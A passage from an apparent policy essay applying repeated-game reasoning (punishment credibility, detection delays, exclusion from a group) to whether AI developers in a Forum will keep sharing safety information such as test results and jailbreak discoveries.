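The threat is hard to believe, however. If one firm defected, the other five would earn 3 each by continuing without it and nothing by stopping. They would be tempted to continue, and a firm that expected this would have little to fear. Barrett, who also analysed repeated dealings, therefore considered only punishments that the other countries would not prefer to call off.

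A punishment aimed only at the defector is more credible. Suppose a firm caught withholding must help everyone for one round while receiving nothing, and the punishment continues until it does. It loses 5 in that round instead of earning 5, which again deters it if δ is above 0.5. Each other firm earns 6 in that round, 1 more than usual, because it does not have to help the defector, so the other firms have no reason to let the defector off. This works for tests and confidential reports, but not for published research.

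Both calculations assume that the others notice within one round. If they needed four rounds, a defector would earn 10 in each round, and δ would have to be above 0.84 even if all five then stopped for good. Some of the developers' promises are easy to check, such as a promise to hire an auditor by the end of December. It's much harder to find out that a company has discovered a dangerous jailbreak and told nobody. An evaluator that works inside several companies might notice, but could warn the others only if its agreements with the companies allowed it.

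Exclusion changes the outcome most, because it removes the reward for staying outside. If members help only one another, each firm in a group of four gives up 3 and receives 6, for a payoff of 3, while the two outsiders get nothing. A fifth firm would gain 4 by joining, and a sixth would gain 5. All six therefore join, as they would at any ratio above 1. The Forum's agreement also limits the information to members, but a member could still read the others' reports without contributing any. The Forum also plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced models. This would spread the benefits but could weaken the incentive to join unless the non-members contribute too.

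Excluding a developer leaves its models less safe, which may affect members as well as the public. A member gains by helping an outsider if the help reduces the member's expected loss from the outsider's accidents by more than c. That could give American developers a reason to send some safety information to Chinese developers even if they get nothing in return.
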